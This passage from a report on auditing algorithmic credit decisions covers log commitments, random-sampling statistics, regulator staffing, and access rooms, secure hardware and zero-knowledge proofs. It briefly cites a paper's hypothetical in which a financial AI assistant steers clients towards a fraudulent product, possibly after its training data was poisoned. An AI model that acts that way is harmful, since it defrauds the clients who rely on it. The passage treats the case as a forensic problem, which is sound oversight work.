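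DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has more money and staff, a new Research and Analytics Division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC. Levine can issue subpoenas. A demonstration is weaker evidence than a subpoenaed record because the employer chooses what to demonstrate and may use a different version in practice.

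European inspections have also found many faults. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies and found that three met all its basic requirements. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office audited makers of AI recruitment tools, with their consent, and issued almost 300 recommendations in 2024. Some of the tools inferred candidates' sex and ethnicity from their names. In these audits, insiders answered questions and showed documents, and the auditors found faults that no proof about a single decision would reveal.

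Authorities also struggle to find out which systems exist, and they can't ask for the log of a system they don't know about. Dutch auditors asked 70 government organisations in 2024 and counted 433 AI systems, of which only about 5 per cent were in the public register. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to a state audit reported in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

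Staff are regulators' scarcest resource. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed people at data protection authorities in all 27 member states and reported in 2024 that handling complaints left many authorities little time for their own investigations. The AI Act requires countries to give their authorities permanent staff with a deep understanding of AI. Buscemi and colleagues describe uneven readiness across member states and attribute it partly to the lack of an agreed list of checks. Their catalogue separates controls, which check procedures and paperwork, from tests of how the system behaves. Controls are easier for a lawyer to carry out. An authority without engineers will probably check that a log exists without examining the records in it.

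Colorado's legislature set aside $46,190 for its attorney general to implement the new law this fiscal year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. That covers only the law's first six months in force, but a useful test of any method meant for regulators is whether it would work for someone with two days a week.

### Opening records at random

The method that comes closest needs no zero-knowledge proofs:

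1. The lender lodges the top value of its log with the regulator every evening, as before.
2. At the end of the year, the regulator draws record numbers at random.
3. The lender has a few days to open those records completely, with their inclusion proofs.
4. The regulator recomputes the hashes with its own software and compares them with the top values it already holds.
5. It investigates the contents, starting with whether the inputs were true.

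As with the test cases for a fairness audit, the draw has to come after the commitments.

If a share f of the records is faulty and the regulator opens k of them, the chance of finding at least one faulty record is

1 − (1 − f)^k

OATH uses the same calculation for its sampled proofs.

| Share of records that are faulty | Openings for a 95% chance of finding one | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
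| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The size of the lender again hardly matters, except that auditing a small lender takes fewer openings, because each record drawn leaves noticeably fewer to search. A lender with 2,000 decisions, 20 of them faulty, requires about 277 openings, and one with 300 decisions, three of them faulty, requires 189.

If opening and checking a record takes half an hour, 299 records take about 150 hours. Colorado's 0.4 of a full-time position amounts to roughly 720 hours a year, enough for four or five such audits if the employee did nothing else in that time. Looking for a fault rate of 0.1 per cent would take about 1,500 hours, so a small office can't realistically search for rare faults.

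If a sample of 299 records contains no faults, the regulator can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the records in the file are faulty, which for our lender still allows almost 1,000. If one of the 299 is faulty, the true rate could be as high as 1.6 per cent. The sensible next step is then to open more records that resemble the faulty one, such as those the same clerk entered.

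A record that the lender can't open has to count as faulty, unless a deletion schedule that it lodged beforehand covers it.

A regulator is often more likely to find a fault if it samples from only part of the file. Suppose our lender refused 40,000 of its 100,000 applicants, and 400 of the refusals have a false reason in the record. The fault rate across the whole file is 0.4 per cent, so opening 299 records at random would find a fault with a probability of about 70 per cent. If the lender first opens only the decision field on every record, the regulator can draw all 299 from the refusals, where the rate is 1 per cent, and the probability rises to 95 per cent.

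Random opening also lets the regulator check whether the stated model made the decisions, provided the lender owns the model. The regulator asks for the model file, hashes it, compares the hash with the commitment the lender made before taking applications, and runs the 299 cases through the model. Running them takes less than a second for a small credit model. If the lender wants to keep its formula secret, the regulator can run the cases on an isolated laptop at the lender's office and leave without a copy.

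A regulator usually can't inspect the weights or training data of a language model that a lender rents over the internet. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigations by what the investigator can access. A model's owner has the weights and the training data, a company that rents the model has only its own logs and instructions, and an outside regulator typically has just inputs and outputs. In the paper's hypothetical case, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The owner could test whether someone had poisoned the training data. The regulator could only probe the assistant's behaviour or build an imitation of it, and would reach the least certain conclusion of the three investigators.

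Dehghantanha and Homayoun also note that nobody outside the supplier can reproduce a rented model's earlier answers after an update, and that there is no standard way to certify which version ran. Their paper is a methodological argument without experiments. It also assumes that an auditor's level of access is fixed, whereas a regulator with subpoena powers can obtain more access if the supplier is within its jurisdiction.

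The regulator ends up with full details of only 299 applicants, about 0.3 per cent of the file, so a breach would expose far less data than if it held a full copy.

### Checking an opened record against the outside world

A commitment can't show whether a recorded income was true, so the regulator needs evidence that the lender didn't write.

The applicant is the best source for checking the lender's record, and usually has a payslip. A scan of it in the lender's files is weaker evidence, because a lender that falsified the record could also have falsified the scan. For credit bureau data, the regulator can ask the bureau what it sent on the date in question. If the loan was approved, the payment appears in another bank's books.

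Regulators cannot check some fields against an outside source. Only the clerk knows whether a free-text note was accurate. The reason for a refusal is recorded only in the lender's systems, but the regulator can test it. If the recorded reason is low income, the regulator can rerun the committed model with a higher income and see whether the decision changes. If a member of staff overruled the model, the regulator has to interview that person.

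If only 40 per cent of 299 applicants reply to the regulator's letter, it will have about 120 checked records. That is enough for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fault if 2.5 per cent of records are faulty, but not if 1 per cent are. To get 299 replies at that rate, the regulator would have to write to about 750 people. Applicants who inflated their income are unlikely to send a payslip, so errors in applicants' favour will be harder to find than errors against them. The letters also need care, because an envelope could reveal to a husband that his wife applied for a loan.

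The outside evidence may also fail to expose a bad record. If it exposes only half of the bad records, a fault rate of 1 per cent looks like 0.5 per cent, and the regulator needs to open 598 records for the same assurance.

### Access rooms, secure hardware and proofs

Random opening depends on a regulator's legal right to see whole records. An auditor without that right has three main alternatives.

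In a controlled access room, approved people analyse the data at a locked workstation or over a restricted remote connection, and staff check every table before releasing it. Statistical offices have run such rooms for decades. Auditors can ask questions that nobody anticipated when designing the system, and can investigate a suspicion across several tables, which no proof allows. The costs are mostly salaries and travel.

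The room is vulnerable because it relies on people and on assumptions about what they can do. The UK's Office for National Statistics, for example, wrongly assumed that its researchers lacked the tools to reverse hashes. A visitor can also remember a politician's income. The lender supplies the room's data, so it could leave out records or clean them up first. The auditor should check the data against the top values that the regulator holds. This check takes seconds.

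With secure hardware, a processor takes the place of the supervised visitor. It runs the program in a sealed part of memory that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. It also hashes the program and signs the hash together with the result, using a key that the chip maker certifies. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the agreed program. The lender could run its model this way on every application with little extra computing, and suitable chips can run even a large language model this way.

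But researchers have repeatedly broken the seal. In 2018 the Foreshadow attack extracted the signing keys of Intel's version, which let an attacker pass off any program as a sealed one. In 2025 a team from Belgium and Britain read and altered protected memory on Intel and AMD servers with a device that cost about $50 to build. Weeks later, an American team's attack, TEE.fail, similarly compromised newer servers with equipment costing under $1,000.

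The 2025 attacks require someone to open the machine and attach a device to its memory. The chip makers' security guarantees exclude such attacks, which is reasonable for a company renting computers in a distant data centre. In an audit, though, the lender may own the machine and have a motive to tamper with it. The auditor should therefore insist that the sealed program runs in a data centre that neither the lender nor its contractors can enter.

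Zero-knowledge proofs don't require a trusted chip or physical security, but their software can also be faulty. In 2022 the security firm Trail of Bits reported that several published proof programs left some public values out of the hash used in the Fiat–Shamir method, which could let a dishonest prover forge proofs. Developers can fix such a bug for new proofs, but older ones from the same software lose much of their value as evidence.

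| | Access room | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Staff to supervise and check results | Suitable servers and an independent data centre | Specialists to write and review each circuit; for big models, computing |
| Who sees personal data | The visiting auditor | Nobody, if the seal holds | Nobody except the lender |
| What the auditor trusts | The room's staff, and the lender's selection of data | The chip maker, and whoever can touch the machine | The mathematics, the circuit and the proof software |
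| Known breaks | Tools and tables that reveal more than expected | Stolen signing keys; cheap devices on the memory | Missing checks in circuits; faulty hashing |
| Questions it can answer | Almost any, including new ones | Any that someone has programmed beforehand | Any that someone has turned into a circuit |

For a researcher with an open-ended question about discrimination, the room is clearly the best of the three methods. Secure hardware is currently the only practical way to check every answer of a large language model confidentially. Proofs suit a narrow question about a small model, such as whether the lender's stated model refused a particular applicant, when many people will want to check the answer for years. Using two methods together makes sense where the stakes justify it, because a thief or a cheating lender would then have to break both.

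### The four questions

Our lender's regulator could start on two of the four questions next year if the lender agreed to lodge its top values, which the AI Act's logging article doesn't require. "Feasible now" in the table means feasible for an authority with legal powers, ordinary computers and one or two people who can program.

| Audit question | Evidence needed | What it leaves unproved | Feasible now? |
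|---|---|---|---|
| Is the record unaltered since the lender made it? | Top values lodged every day; 299 records opened at random with inclusion proofs | That the record was true when the lender made it | Yes, with free software |
| Is every decision in the log? | Receipts issued before the decision; counts from a web gateway or credit bureau; applicants who check | Anything about people whom staff turned away before issuing a receipt | Partly. Counts work for online applications, but receipts would need a new rule or the lender's consent |
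| Did the stated model produce this output from these inputs? | A commitment to the model before applications open; the model file and the opened records, or a zero-knowledge proof for each decision | That the inputs were true; why staff overruled the model | Yes for a small model the lender owns. No for a rented language model, unless the supplier cooperates |
| Are outcomes lawful across groups? | The decision for every applicant, and each applicant's group from records, a survey or an estimate | Why a gap exists and whether the law excuses it; how small groups fare | Partly. Yes for sex, where the lender records it; rarely for ethnicity or disability in Europe |
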